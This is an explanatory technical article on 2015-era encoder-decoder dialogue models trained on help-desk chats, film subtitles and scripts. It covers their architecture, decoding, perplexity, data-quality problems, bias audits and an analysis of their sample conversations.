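# Encoder-decoder dialogue models trained on help-desk and movie-script corpora: what they learned and where they fail

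## What is an encoder-decoder dialogue model?

An encoder-decoder dialogue model is a neural network that learns to reply to people from recorded conversations rather than from hand-written rules. Its encoder turns an incoming message into a list of numbers, and its decoder turns those numbers into a reply, one word at a time. Researchers train the network on a very large number of exchanges, adjusting its internal weights until it gives a high probability to what the second speaker said.

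The encoder-decoder design came from machine translation, and in 2015 several groups tried it on conversation. Vinyals and Le at Google trained such networks on chats from a computer help desk and on film subtitles (*A Neural Conversational Model*, 2015). Serban, Sordoni and colleagues in Montreal used film scripts and added another network to track the sequence of turns, where a turn is what one speaker says before the other speaks (*Building End-To-End Dialogue Systems Using Generative Hierarchical Neural Network Models*, 2015).

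### Rules, stored replies and translation

Early chatbots ran on hand-written rules. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA (1966) had templates for a psychotherapist's side of a conversation, and its successors also mostly kept to a single scenario, since every new topic needs new templates. Systems with a practical job, such as booking a flight, were similarly hard to extend because engineers had to define in advance the states that a conversation could be in.

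Retrieval systems store many real exchanges instead of using templates. Given a new message, they find the most similar stored message and return the reply that somebody once gave to it. The replies are fluent because people wrote them. But Shang, Lu and Li (2015) point out in *Neural Responding Machine for Short-Text Conversation* that replies written in advance are hard to fit to a particular message or style. For example, a stored reply may match well on most words but name the wrong person.

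Ritter, Cherry and Dolan (2011), in *Data-Driven Response Generation in Social Media*, proposed treating replying as translation, with the message as the source language and the reply as the target. They had noticed that neighbouring turns often have parallel structure. For example, when one Twitter user writes that a soup smells gorgeous and another bets that it looks delicious, "smells" corresponds to "looks" and "gorgeous" to "delicious". They trained a phrase-based translation program on the first two turns of about 1.3 million Twitter conversations. Such a program learns from counts which phrases in a message tend to go with which phrases in a reply.

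Without modification, the program tended to repeat messages back. Its reply to the soup message was the same sentence with the ending changed to "and you smell gorgeous!" This happened because messages and replies were both in English, so the phrase most strongly associated with "soup" was "soup". Ritter and colleagues removed phrase pairs in which one phrase contained the other, and they penalised replies that shared many words with the message. Human judges then compared pairs of systems, using 200 posts for each comparison. They preferred the translation system's replies to those of two retrieval systems on 65% and 59% of posts, and to a human-written reply on 15%. Agreement between the judges was only fair, and they judged each reply in isolation, so the 15% doesn't measure how well the system could hold a conversation.

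The analogy with translation is imperfect because a reply, unlike a translation, need not mean the same as the text it responds to. Shang and colleagues give an example of two suitable but unrelated replies to a person who posts that they are having a fish sandwich. One reader objects that it is eleven in the morning, and another asks which restaurant.

Researchers began applying neural networks to conversational replies in the first half of 2015. In *A Neural Network Approach to Context-Sensitive Generation of Conversational Responses* (2015), Sordoni, Galley and colleagues trained a network on three-turn Twitter exchanges so that it could take account of what came before the message. The network re-ranked candidate replies from translation and retrieval systems rather than writing its own, and judges preferred the result by small margins. Shang and colleagues trained an encoder-decoder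 to write the replies itself, using 4.4 million pairs of posts and comments from the Chinese microblog Weibo. Their raters found 39% of the best version's replies suitable, against 30% for retrieval and 6% for phrase-based translation.

### From "ABC" to "WXYZ"

Vinyals and Le took their framework from *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014), a translation paper they wrote with Ilya Sutskever. In their example of a two-turn conversation, the first person says "ABC" and the second replies "WXYZ". Each letter stands for a token, which is a word, punctuation mark or special symbol that the model handles as one unit.

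The encoder is a recurrent network, which means that it applies the same calculation at every token and carries a result forward. That result is the hidden state, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers that starts at zero. On reading A, the network combines the numbers that represent A with the hidden state and gets a new hidden state. It does the same with B, then C, then a marker for the end of the turn:

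h₁ = f(h₀, A), h₂ = f(h₁, B), h₃ = f(h₂, C), v = f(h₃, end)

In the simplest version, f multiplies the old state and the token's numbers by matrices of learned weights, adds the two products, and squashes each sum into a fixed range. Because each state depends on the one before, "ABC" and "CBA" give different final states. The model's only record of the message is the last state, v, which Vinyals and Le call the "thought vector".

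The decoder starts from v. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, a step known as the softmax. Suppose that W comes out on top. The program writes W, feeds it back in as the next input, updates the hidden state and obtains a fresh set of probabilities, from which it takes X. This goes on until the chosen token is the end marker. The probability of the whole reply is therefore a product:

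p(W, X, Y, Z, end | A, B, C) = p(W | v) × p(X | v, W) × p(Y | v, W, X) × p(Z | v, W, X, Y) × p(end | v, W, X, Y, Z)

The vertical bar means "given". The end marker has its own factor because the model must also assign a probability to stopping. Without that factor, the probabilities would sum to 1 separately for each reply length, rather than across replies of all lengths.

Training uses the same product. For each recorded pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded reply, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

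loss = −[log p(W | v) + log p(X | v, W) + … + log p(end | v, W, X, Y, Z)]

A recorded token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it probability 0.5, and 4.6 if the model gave it probability 0.01. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, and the training program then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. This is called maximum-likelihood training because lowering the loss means raising the probability the model gives to the recorded words.

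Two features of training strongly affect how such models behave. First, the decoder receives the recorded tokens as its inputs during training, whatever it would have written itself. In use it receives its own output instead, so an odd word early in a reply affects everything after it. Second, the loss depends only on the reply that one person happened to give. If the recording has the question about the restaurant, the probability that the model put on a remark about the time of day does not reduce the loss. Vinyals and Le acknowledged this, writing that their model did well "despite optimizing the wrong objective function".

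The encoder can also read earlier turns of the conversation, called the context or dialogue history. The simplest method is to join the turns end to end so that the encoder reads them as one long message.

### Long messages: gated units and attention

Plain recurrent networks have trouble learning from long messages. To learn that the first word of a message affects the last word of a reply, training has to pass a correction back through every step in between, and each step multiplies it by another factor. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012) analysed this problem in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*. If the factors stay below 1, the correction shrinks exponentially with distance, so fifty factors of 0.9 leave about half a percent of it. If they exceed 1, the correction can explode, and fifty factors of 1.1 multiply it by 117. To prevent the explosion, they proposed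 scaling the correction down whenever its size passes a threshold, a method now known as gradient clipping, which Vinyals and Le used.

The vanishing is harder to deal with, and the usual answer was to change the unit. The long short-term memory unit, or LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, adds a memory cell and learned "gates" that control what enters and leaves it. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, devised a simpler relative with two gates, the gated recurrent unit or GRU. Its central equation is short:

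new state = z × old state + (1 − z) × candidate state

Here z is the update gate, a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes for each entry of the state at each token. When z is close to 1, the old value passes through almost unchanged, so the factor at that step is close to 1 and the correction shrinks little as it passes back. A reset gate determines how much of the old state goes into the candidate. Vinyals and Le used LSTMs; Shang and colleagues and Serban and colleagues used GRUs.

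Even so, LSTMs did worse when related words were far apart. Sutskever and colleagues found that their LSTM translated much better when it read the source sentence backwards, which puts the first words of the source next to the first words of the translation.

Gates don't solve the other problem, which is that v has the same size whether the message has three words or fifty. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this was a bottleneck and introduced attention to avoid it. With attention, the encoder keeps its state at every token instead of only the last. Before writing each word, the decoder scores each of these states against its own current state, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the encoder states. When the decoder is about to write W, the weights might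 be 0.7 on A, 0.2 on B and 0.1 on C; for X they will be different.

Attention improved translation substantially. On BLEU, which measures word overlap with a human translation, Bahdanau and colleagues' network scored 26.8 with attention and 17.8 without it. With attention, translation quality also held steady on sentences of fifty words or more, whereas without it quality dropped. Results in dialogue were mixed. Attention helped Shang and colleagues, whose best system combined it with a summary of the whole post, but Vinyals and Le found no significant gain on film subtitles. One likely reason is that the words of a reply, unlike those of a translation, seldom correspond to particular words in the input.

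### Choosing the words

A trained model supplies probabilities, and somebody still has to decide how to get a reply out of them. With a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens there are eight trillion possible three-token replies, so checking them all is hopeless. Suppose that the message is "did it work?" and that the model's first word is "it" with probability 0.5, "yes" with 0.4 and "no" with 0.1. Three of the possible replies, with invented numbers and leaving out the end marker, are:

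| Reply | First word | Second word | Third word | Whole reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| it did not | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| it did work | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| yes thank you | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.29 |

Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step. Here it picks "it", then "did", then "not", producing a reply less than half as probable as "yes thank you". Picking "it" first ruled out the more probable reply, because greedy decoding cannot change earlier tokens.

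Beam search keeps several partial replies at each step. With a beam of two, it keeps "it" (0.5) and "yes" (0.4) after the first step. It then extends both with every word in the vocabulary and keeps the best two results, "yes thank" (0.32) and "it did" (0.20). One more step gives "yes thank you". The search is still approximate, because it may drop the first word of the best reply early. In Sutskever and colleagues' translation tests, a beam of two gave most of the improvement. Their best set of networks scored 33.0 on BLEU with a beam of one (greedy decoding), 34.5 with a beam of two and 34.8 with a beam of twelve.

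Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability. Over many tries, the model in the example would answer "yes thank you" about 29% of the time and "it did not" 12%. About 10% of replies would begin with "no", which neither of the other methods could produce here. Sampling makes replies more varied, but it occasionally picks an improbable word, and the model must then continue the reply from that word.

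### Perplexity

The usual measure of how well a model predicts text is perplexity. For a text of N tokens that the model did not train on,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | everything before it) )

where Σ means the sum over all N tokens. This is the training loss per token with the logarithm undone. Take a text of three tokens to which the model gives the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/64. In bits, that is in logarithms to base 2, they cost 1, 2 and 6, an average of 3 bits per token, and 2³ = 8. So the perplexity is 8, and the model is on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among eight equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

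Vinyals and Le's help-desk model had a perplexity of 8, or 3 bits per token. They compared it with an n-gram model, which estimates the next word from counts of the few words before it (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *N-gram Language Models*). The n-gram model had a perplexity of 18, or about 4.2 bits per token. Over ten tokens, this difference of 1.2 bits per token means the network typically gives the recorded words some 3,300 times the probability that the n-gram model does.

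That comparison is fair because both models were tested on the same text, but perplexities from different corpora can't be compared this way. Help-desk staff repeat themselves, asking for the operating system and wishing people a good day, so any model can predict their next word more easily than a film character's. Vinyals and Le's models reached a perplexity of 8 on help-desk chats and 17 on subtitles, but these figures don't show which model learned more from its data.

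Vocabulary also distorts perplexity. Models of this period replaced each word outside a fixed list with a single "unknown" symbol, which is easier to predict than the rare words it stands for. Vinyals and Le kept 20,000 words for the help desk and 100,000 for the subtitles; Serban and colleagues kept 10,000 and also replaced names and numbers with placeholders. A vocabulary that contained only the unknown symbol would give a perfect perplexity of 1. The way a program splits text into tokens also affects perplexity, because the formula includes the number of tokens, N. If one model splits a text into 1,000 tokens with perplexity 8, and another splits the same text into 1,500 and gives it the same total probability, the second model's perplexity is 4. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, tries to correct for this.

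## What conversations were the models trained on?

An encoder-decoder learns from pairs of messages and replies, so what it learns depends on whether the second text in each pair answers the first. Help-desk logs and film scripts show who is speaking, but researchers who used subtitles had to guess the speaker.

### Help-desk chats

Vinyals and Le took their smaller dataset from a chat service in which specialists help people with computer problems. A typical session is 400 words long. The training set has 30 million tokens, or roughly 75,000 sessions of that length, and they used another 3 million tokens as a validation set to measure perplexity. The dataset is proprietary, so outside researchers cannot inspect it or repeat the experiment.

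The help-desk logs show who wrote each message, and the model's vocabulary includes special tokens for the speaker and the change of turn. The model could therefore learn what a specialist says to a customer, not just which sentence tends to follow another. Vinyals and Le removed common names, numbers and full web addresses, which kept the routine of a support session but took out many of the details that distinguish one customer's problem from another's.

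The nearest public equivalent is *The Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus* (Lowe, Pow and colleagues, 2015), almost a million two-person dialogues extracted from chat rooms where users of Ubuntu, a free operating system, help one another. It contains over 7 million turns and 100 million words. Many people talk at once in these rooms, so any mistake about who is answering whom pairs a message with the wrong reply.

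Serban, Lowe and colleagues (2015), in *A Survey of Available Corpora for Building Data-Driven Dialogue Systems*, thought the help-desk model's sample conversations were much better than those of more complex models trained on Ubuntu chats, although they regarded the two corpora as similar in size and purpose. They think the likely reason is that support staff often follow a script. To illustrate, they imagine two equally large datasets of conversations about bus times, one with an operator who improvises and chats and the other with an operator who reads from a script. A model can learn the scripted operator's part more easily because it varies less, but the resulting model is pedantic and can't make small talk. Their comparison of the real models is weak evidence because it rests on a few printed samples.

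Lowe and colleagues also set a task in which a model picks the true next message from several candidates instead of writing one. Ten years later, *Enhancing Dialogue Systems with Discourse-Level Understanding Using Deep Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2025) still used the corpus this way, mixing the true message with one, two or five wrong ones. A model can do well at this task without being able to write a usable reply.

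### Subtitles as conversation

For their larger dataset, Vinyals and Le used OpenSubtitles, which Jörg Tiedemann compiled from a website where people upload subtitles for films and television. They removed formatting tags and hyperlinks and treated each sentence as the reply to the one before it, so each served as both a message and a reply. The training set had 62 million sentences (923 million tokens), and the validation set had 26 million (395 million tokens), or about 15 tokens per sentence. The English subtitles in a later release, which Lison and Tiedemann describe in *OpenSubtitles2016*, average about 7 tokens per sentence, so Vinyals and Le's token totals probably count each sentence twice.

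Subtitles don't include speaker names. If a detective says "Sit down. You look tired. Where were you last night?" and the suspect answers "At home," Vinyals and Le's method pairs each sentence with the next, making three pairs. In two of them, the detective replies to himself. The method also pairs the last line of one scene with the first line of the next.

A subtitle should have at most two lines of 40 to 50 characters and stay on screen for one to six seconds, so a sentence may run over several subtitles. Lison and Tiedemann's program uses punctuation and the time between subtitles to rejoin the pieces. Many subtitle files come from software that reads text off the video image and often confuses "i", "I" and "l". Lison and Tiedemann's program corrected about 9 million words, including some with misplaced accents, across eleven languages. According to *A Literature Survey of Recent Advances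 in Chatbots* (2022), scene descriptions and closed captions also appear among the spoken lines.

Akama, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Filtering Noisy Dialogue Corpora by Connectivity and Content Relatedness*, asked people whether pairs of consecutive English lines were acceptable as dialogue. The raters accepted only half of the pairs and clearly rejected over a quarter. In one rejected pair, "It'll be like you never left" is followed by a remark about painting a white line on the street. These shares don't measure false replies exactly, because some rejected pairs may be real exchanges that make sense only with the picture, and some accepted pairs may be two sentences from the same speaker.

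Researchers kept using the subtitles even though they knew about the problem. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) trained on subtitles but considered them potentially unreliable for evaluation, so they tuned and tested their models on pairs from film scripts, which name the speaker of each line. *Non-Autoregressive Neural Dialogue Generation* (2020) followed the same procedure and acknowledged that the assumption of one line per turn is "often violated".

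### Repairing the pairs

A program can recover the missing speakers by matching a film's subtitles to its script and copying the names across. Wang, Zhang and colleagues identified the speaker correctly 82% of the time this way in *Automatic Construction of Discourse Corpora for Dialogue Translation*. Where there is no script, a classifier can guess from wording and timing whether two consecutive sentences belong to the same turn. One such classifier was right 78% of the time, on a task that human annotators also found difficult.

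Lison and Bibauw (2017), in *Not All Dialogues are Created Equal*, tried to make bad pairs count for less. They matched subtitles with the scripts of 1,069 films and 6,398 television episodes. From these they selected pairs in which the speaker changes, only two people are talking, and neither line names a fictional character. Only 95,624 pairs qualified, about 0.1% of the corpus. A network learned to tell these pairs from random ones, and then gave every pair in the corpus a weight w between 0 and 1. The training loss became

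loss = Σ wᵢ × (loss on pair i)

so a pair with weight 0.1 contributes a tenth as much as it would with weight 1.

The method was tested on retrieval models. Given ten candidate replies to a question from a film script, the model trained with weights ranked the true reply first 47% of the time, compared with 44% for the model trained without them. On theatre plays, the figures were 56% and 52%. In one test conversation, a general introduces himself and asks whether the listener recognises his voice. The unweighted model chose a line in which another general introduces himself, which would make sense as a continuation but not as a reply. The weighted model chose a line beginning "Yes, sir."

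Human judges gave the weighted model 3.04 overall and the unweighted one 2.97 on a five-point scale, a small difference that could easily be due to chance. They also agreed poorly with one another, perhaps because film dialogue depends on scenes they could not see.

Akama and colleagues got a clearer result by filtering the training pairs. They scored 79 million subtitle pairs on whether the two lines contain phrases that often go together, such as "where is" and "at", and on whether the lines share a topic. They then discarded the lower-scoring half and trained a Transformer, a newer encoder-decoder design that uses attention instead of recurrence, on the rest. Raters gave 85% of its replies at least the middle score, against 62% for the same network trained on all the pairs. Its replies were also more varied, with 853 distinct two-word sequences instead of 238. The pair scores agreed only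 moderately with human judgement (a correlation of 0.38) and the filter discarded many good pairs, but 40 million pairs remained. Since only the training data differed, part of the trouble with subtitle-trained models must come from how the lines are paired.

### The same film in training and validation

A validation set shows how well a model predicts new text only if the text is new to the model. Vinyals and Le kept both sentences of a pair on the same side of the split, but they do not mention keeping all the subtitles of a film together. The OpenSubtitles website often has several files for one film. In the 2016 release, Lison and Tiedemann count 322,000 English files for 106,000 films and episodes, and the previous release had 310,000 files for 65,000. If one file for a film went into training and another into validation, the model had already been trained on much of that film's dialogue,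 and the perplexity of 17 would be too low.

In *An Empirical Study on the Overlapping Problem of Open-Domain Dialogue Datasets*, Wen, Luo and Mou (2022) found that 34% of the test examples in a later split of OpenSubtitles were identical to training examples. Grouping files by their entry in the film database IMDb does not fully prevent this, because versions of the same film can have separate entries. They give the example of the South Korean film *My Sassy Girl* and its American remake, whose dialogues overlap heavily.

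Wen and colleagues then trained a small Transformer on the data. On a version of BLEU that counts words and two-word sequences, it scored 15 on the original test set and 3 after they removed near-duplicates. When they gave it a line addressed to "my dear Hobbit", it wrote "What happened, Gandalf?", which is the film's next line word for word. Vinyals and Le used a different split and a different model, so these figures don't show how far their result was off.

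### Film scripts

Serban and colleagues avoided both problems by using scripts and by dividing up the films before making training examples. They started from *Movie-DiC* (Banchs, 2012), a corpus of 132,229 dialogues with 764,146 turns from 753 films. They turned it into MovieTriples, a set of three-turn exchanges in which one character speaks, another replies, and the first speaks again.

| Part of MovieTriples | Films | Three-turn exchanges |
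|---|---|---|
| Training | 484 | 196,308 |
| Validation | 65 | 24,717 |
| Test | 65 | 24,271 |

The training set has about 10 million tokens, an average of 53 per exchange. That is a third of the help-desk set and about 1% of Vinyals and Le's count for the subtitles, but the examples are cleaner. A special token ends each turn, and another shows where the same character continues after a break. The model never sees more than two earlier turns when it predicts a reply, so it can't learn how a reply depends on anything before them.

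Serban and colleagues also lowercased the text. Their vocabulary is small, so the symbol for unknown words appears about once per exchange. They replace every name with the same placeholder, so a model cannot tell whether two names in an exchange refer to the same person, or learn to give a name when someone asks for one. Lison and Bibauw's version loses less information because it gives each person in an exchange a separate placeholder.

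Because MovieTriples is small, Serban and colleagues first trained some of their models on SubTle, a set of question-answer pairs that other researchers had extracted from subtitles. They report about 5.5 million pairs, but Serban, Lowe and colleagues list 3.35 million, so the figures may refer to different versions.

The other widely used script collection is the Cornell Movie-Dialogs Corpus. It is usually cited as *Chameleons in imagined conversations* (2011), a study by Cristian Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lillian Lee of how speakers adapt their style to each other. The corpus has over 220,000 exchanges between more than 9,000 characters in 617 films, according to the announcement by Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2012), *Movie-Dialogs Corpus*. The corpus also includes details such as a film's genre and a character's gender. Serban, Lowe and colleagues treated the exchanges as separate dialogues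 and, since the corpus has only about 300,000 lines, concluded that many dialogues are a single line long. An exchange is more probably a pair of neighbouring lines, because a four-line conversation contains three such pairs.

### Film talk and real talk

Serban and colleagues hoped film scripts would help in building systems that people speak to. They cited the linguist Forchini, who regards film language as a possible source for teaching spoken language. In their survey, Serban, Lowe and colleagues argue that film characters take turns and return greetings as real speakers do, and talk about many subjects in many settings. Film dialogue is also more compact than real speech, with less garbling and repetition, which may help a model.

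The same survey gives reasons for caution. Scripted talk has fewer filler words, has to be dramatic, and depends on events that the text doesn't record. If one character says "Put that down", a sensible reply depends on what the other is holding. Lison and Bibauw make a similar point about names, which often refer to someone visible on screen.

The lack of a visible scene in movie dialogue is probably a bigger problem for a dialogue model than the lack of filler words. A model can learn ordinary grammar and greetings from film characters, but not why a character gave a particular reply if the reason appears only on screen. Twitter conversations have a similar weakness because they often refer to outside events. Help-desk chats have less of this problem, since the customer and the specialist mostly have only the text to go on.

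Jason Williams and Steve Young argued in 2007 that conversations between humans are the wrong data for systems built for practical tasks, because people take turns differently with a machine and different misunderstandings arise. Serban, Lowe and colleagues think this objection applies mainly to spoken systems, where speech-recognition errors matter a great deal. They consider human dialogue the more suitable source for open conversation.

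### Offensive and biased text

In *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems*, Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2017) ran an automatic detector of hate speech and offensive language over four dialogue corpora. They also trained two models, HRED and VHRED, on Twitter conversations and ran the detector over the models' replies. HRED is the turn-by-turn model of Serban and colleagues, and VHRED is a variant with an added random component.

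| Text | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 0.63% | 3.63% |
| Reddit, politics | 2.38% | 4.50% |
| Cornell film scripts | 0.66% | 2.28% |
| Ubuntu chats | 0.01% | 0.13% |
| HRED replies, sampling | 0.65% | 4.06% |
| HRED replies, beam search | 0.01% | 0.21% |
| VHRED replies, sampling | 0.47% | 3.60% |
| VHRED replies, beam search | 0.06% | 0.48% |

When Henderson and colleagues sampled replies, the models produced offensive language about as often as the Twitter users had, as one would expect from maximum-likelihood training. With beam search, HRED's rate fell to about a twentieth of that. The model had still learned the offensive material, but the search for likely replies seldom reached it.

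The detector mistakenly classed talk of "killing a process" (stopping a program) in the Ubuntu chats as hate speech, and Henderson and colleagues had to correct for this. Its score for the Cornell scripts also doesn't show whether a line belongs to a villain whom the film condemns. This matters little for a model trained on the lines alone, because its training data doesn't include the film's judgement of the character either. The audit did not include OpenSubtitles or the help-desk chats.

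Henderson and colleagues also scored the corpora for biased wording on a scale from 0 to 3. Ubuntu scored 0.07, and the other three scored about 0.15. Many dialogue models also use word representations, which are lists of numbers learned from other text. Serban and colleagues, for example, started some of their models with representations learned from about 100 billion words of Google News. In a separate experiment, Henderson and colleagues trained two language models on another large text collection, one with standard representations and one with a version that other researchers had adjusted to reduce gender bias. They then had the models continue sentences that began with stereotypically male or female occupations.

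With the standard representations, 75% of the gendered words that followed male-stereotyped occupations were male, and the share was still 72% after female-stereotyped occupations. The adjusted representations lowered these figures by only one or two percentage points, so most of the imbalance must have come from the training text.

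## What did Vinyals and Le's help-desk and subtitle models learn?

Vinyals and Le trained a separate model on each of their datasets. The help-desk model was the smaller, with a single LSTM layer of 1,024 memory cells and a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens. It reached a perplexity of 8 on the validation chats, compared with 18 for the n-gram model.

These figures show that the network predicted the next word much better, but not why. Some of the advantage may come from reading the customer's message, and some from keeping track of more than a few words of the reply so far, which helps with long stock phrases whatever the customer wrote. Training the same network without the customers' messages would separate the two effects, but Vinyals and Le report no such test. The only evidence of how the model responds to a customer is therefore three sample sessions.

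### Three support sessions

In one session the customer cannot reach a VPN, a private connection to a company's network. The model greets the customer and asks which operating system they use, and the customer says Linux. It then asks for the error message, the version of the connection software, and whether the customer is at home or at work. It gives a web address where the customer can log in and asks whether the connection works. When the customer says yes, the model offers further help and wishes them a nice night. Vinyals and Le confirm that the web page had information about VPN access. A few of the model's lines are garbled, including one near the end that reads "you are other than" followed by a name.

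A session about a crashing browser goes less smoothly. The customer again says that the operating system is Linux. The model outputs an unintelligible line about "system performance, nasser, tools" and a question about whether the machine runs Windows. It then outputs a statement that the machine has Linux and, in the next line, a question about whether it has Windows XP or Windows 7. After the customer repeats that it is Linux, the model gives commands that update the software on Ubuntu and related versions of Linux. This advice is reasonable, so the word "Linux" did affect the output. But in many of the training chats, a question about the Windows version probably followed the question about the operating system, and the model reproduced that sequence too. Its later output includes a line about the mail not loading, although nobody had mentioned mail.

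The remaining session is about a forgotten password. The model first responds "ok great". It then says that it has to verify who is at the machine and proposes a video call, as a careful specialist would.

All three sessions follow the order of a real support call: a greeting, questions about the system and the fault, instructions, a check that they worked, an offer of further help and a goodbye. The content in the middle is less reliable than the order. The sessions were simulated, with a person playing the customer, so no real fault was repaired when the customer wrote "now it works". In the browser session the model offers to take remote control of the machine and soon afterwards reports "its done". It writes these lines because specialists write them when they have connected to a customer's computer, but it could only produce text and had no such connection.

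A model trained at Microsoft on a different help desk's chats behaved similarly. Yao, Zweig and Peng (2015), in *Attention with Intention for a Neural Network Conversation Model*, used 10,000 support chats and a more elaborate encoder-decoder, with attention and an extra network that tracks the conversation from turn to turn. In their sample conversation, the user reports a computer that is not responding. The model asks about error messages and recent changes, then whether the computer runs Windows 7, and the user says it runs Linux. After one more question, the model offers premium support, with a free repeat if the fault comes back within 30 days. It asks for a phone number, thanks the user for waiting, and finishes with a customer survey, without ever suggesting a cause or a fix. Presumably many of the recorded chats led to a sale, so the model learned the order of a sales call.

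*An Attentional Neural Conversation Model with Improved Specificity* (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2016), a follow-up with 141,204 chats, plotted the internal state of such a model at each turn. The states that led to greetings formed a clear group, and so did those that led to closing the chat. Many of the other states formed no group that the researchers could label. This fits the sample sessions, where the opening and the ending are the most convincing parts.

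The same study included a plain encoder-decoder like that of Vinyals and Le, with 200-cell layers. Its perplexity was 12.64, against 280.5 for an n-gram model. That gap is far wider than Vinyals and Le's 8 against 18, which mostly shows how much such comparisons depend on the n-gram model. The plain network scored only 1.82 out of 100 on BLEU, which gives low scores to good replies worded differently from the specialist's. The score is probably also low, despite the low perplexity, partly because the model has to continue from its own words when it writes a reply.

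### The subtitle model

The subtitle model had two LSTM layers of 4,096 cells each and a vocabulary of 100,000 words. Scoring every word directly from the top layer's 4,096 outputs would have taken about 410 million weights, so Vinyals and Le first compressed the outputs to 2,048 values, which roughly halved the number of weights.

The subtitle model's perplexity was 17, against 28 for a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the previous four. That is about 0.7 fewer bits per token, compared with a reduction of 1.2 bits for the help-desk model. The reduction may be smaller because a film line depends less on the line before it than a specialist's reply depends on the customer's message. The two n-gram models may also have differed in strength.

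Attention gave no significant gain on either the training or the validation data. If it had helped the network to fit the training pairs but not to generalise, the training perplexity would have fallen. The final hidden state was probably already large enough to hold one short line of dialogue.

Vinyals and Le then typed questions to the model and printed the answers, grouped by theme. Most of the answers fall into five kinds:

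| Kind of answer | What the user asked | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Word taken from the message | His name, having just said that it was John | "john" |
| | The colour of a yellow car | "yellow" |
| Word association | Its opinion of Tesla | "he's a good conductor" |
| | Its opinion of Cleopatra | "she's very regal" |
| Small fact | How many legs a cat has | "four, i think" |
| | How many legs a spider has | "three, i think" |
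| Arithmetic | Two plus two | "four" |
| | Ten minus two | "seventy-two" |
| Evasion | The definition of morality | "i don't have ethics" |

The name question is the most careful test in the set. Vinyals and Le asked it twice, changing only the name from David to John, and the answer changed accordingly. Since the network had no attention, the final hidden state had to contain the name for the decoder to write it. They also asked the model to choose between a leader and a follower, with the options in both orders. It chose "leader" each time, so it was not just repeating the last option. Copying a word from the question could also produce a wrong answer, as when the model gave the colour of water as "water". The name and the question were in the same message, and the subtitle model was trained on pairs of single sentences, so it had no training in using a name from several turns earlier.

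A reader of many film scripts might pick up similar associations. The model called Messi "a great player" and Skywalker "a hero". Its answer about Tesla applied a fact about electricity to a person, and it called Bill Clinton "a billionaire", perhaps because of Bill Gates. Vinyals and Le point out that the model used the right pronouns, with "he" for Messi, "she" for Cleopatra and "it" for England in the reign of Elizabeth.

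Many of the wrong answers are still the right type of answer. Questions about how many legs an animal has get a number, and so do subtractions. Questions about the purpose of something usually get a phrase beginning with "to", even when it makes little sense. Asked the purpose of dying, for example, the model answers "to have a life". This is a lot to learn from unlabelled subtitles, but a model can learn that "how many" calls for a number without learning the correct number.

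The model fails entirely when asked to define morality. The user repeatedly asks for a definition, at one point adding that he is quite upset. The replies include a counter-question about altruism, a remark about God, "you're not a cop", and four versions of "I don't know". The closest the model gets to a definition is the word "integrity", and when the user asks what that is, it replies with an apology. Most of these lines would fit somewhere in a film argument about ethics, where characters rarely stop to define a term.

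### Was it common-sense reasoning?

Vinyals and Le concluded that the model could sometimes perform "simple forms of common sense reasoning". If that means giving answers that agree with everyday knowledge, the transcripts support it in part. Of the sixteen answers in the general-knowledge conversation, ten are right, if "he is a hero" counts for Skywalker. The model correctly wrote that a cat has a tail, has no wing and cannot fly. But reasoning usually means working out something new from what one already knows, and hardly any of the questions require that. Two that do are ten minus two and thirty plus forty, and the model wrongly answered the second with "Sixty?".

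As evidence that the model did more than look up old replies, Vinyals and Le said that most of the printed questions were not in the training set. The exception they gave was the first conversation, in which the model gives its name as Julia and its birth date as 20 July 1977. Those answers may be lines copied from films, like the reply about Gandalf that Wen and colleagues got from their model.

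For the other conversations, the statement rules out that the model recited an exact match, but not that it guessed well from similar questions. Wen and colleagues measure the similarity of two lines as twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both, so "can a cat fly" and "can a pig fly" score 2 × 3 / 8 = 0.75. A model that had often seen "no" after questions like the second would get the first right without having learned anything about cats. Asking whether a bird can fly would help test this, but the printed conversations include no such question. The questions about a tail and a wing are a better test, since their wording is nearly the same and their answers differ, but they are only one pair. Vinyals and Le also chose which conversations to print, and do not report how many others they tried.

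A later study looked inside smaller models of the same type. Saleh, Deutsch and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Neural Dialog Models for Conversational Understanding*, trained networks on everyday conversations from a website for learners of English, and then froze them. They fed new text to each frozen network and trained a small classifier to answer questions about the text from the network's internal state alone. If the classifier succeeds, the state must contain the relevant information. For comparison, they gave another classifier only an average of ready-made word representations, which mostly ignores word order. The accuracies for the plain recurrent network were:

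| Task | Encoder's final state | Averaged word representations | Always guessing the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What type of answer a question needs | 80% | 84% | 19% |
| Whether one turn agrees with another, contradicts it, or neither | 55% | 71% | 35% |
| Which person or thing an ambiguous pronoun refers to | 49% | 48% | 56% |

The top row fits how the subtitle model answered questions about legs and sums. The encoder's state contains a lot of information about the type of answer, though no more than the words alone provide. The pronoun task is closer to a test of common sense. In one example, John can't see the stage with Billy in front of him "because he is so tall", and the classifier must decide who is tall. Both methods did worse than always guessing the same answer. This is weak evidence against the networks in particular, because the task has only about 600 training examples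 and nothing else Saleh and colleagues tried did well either.

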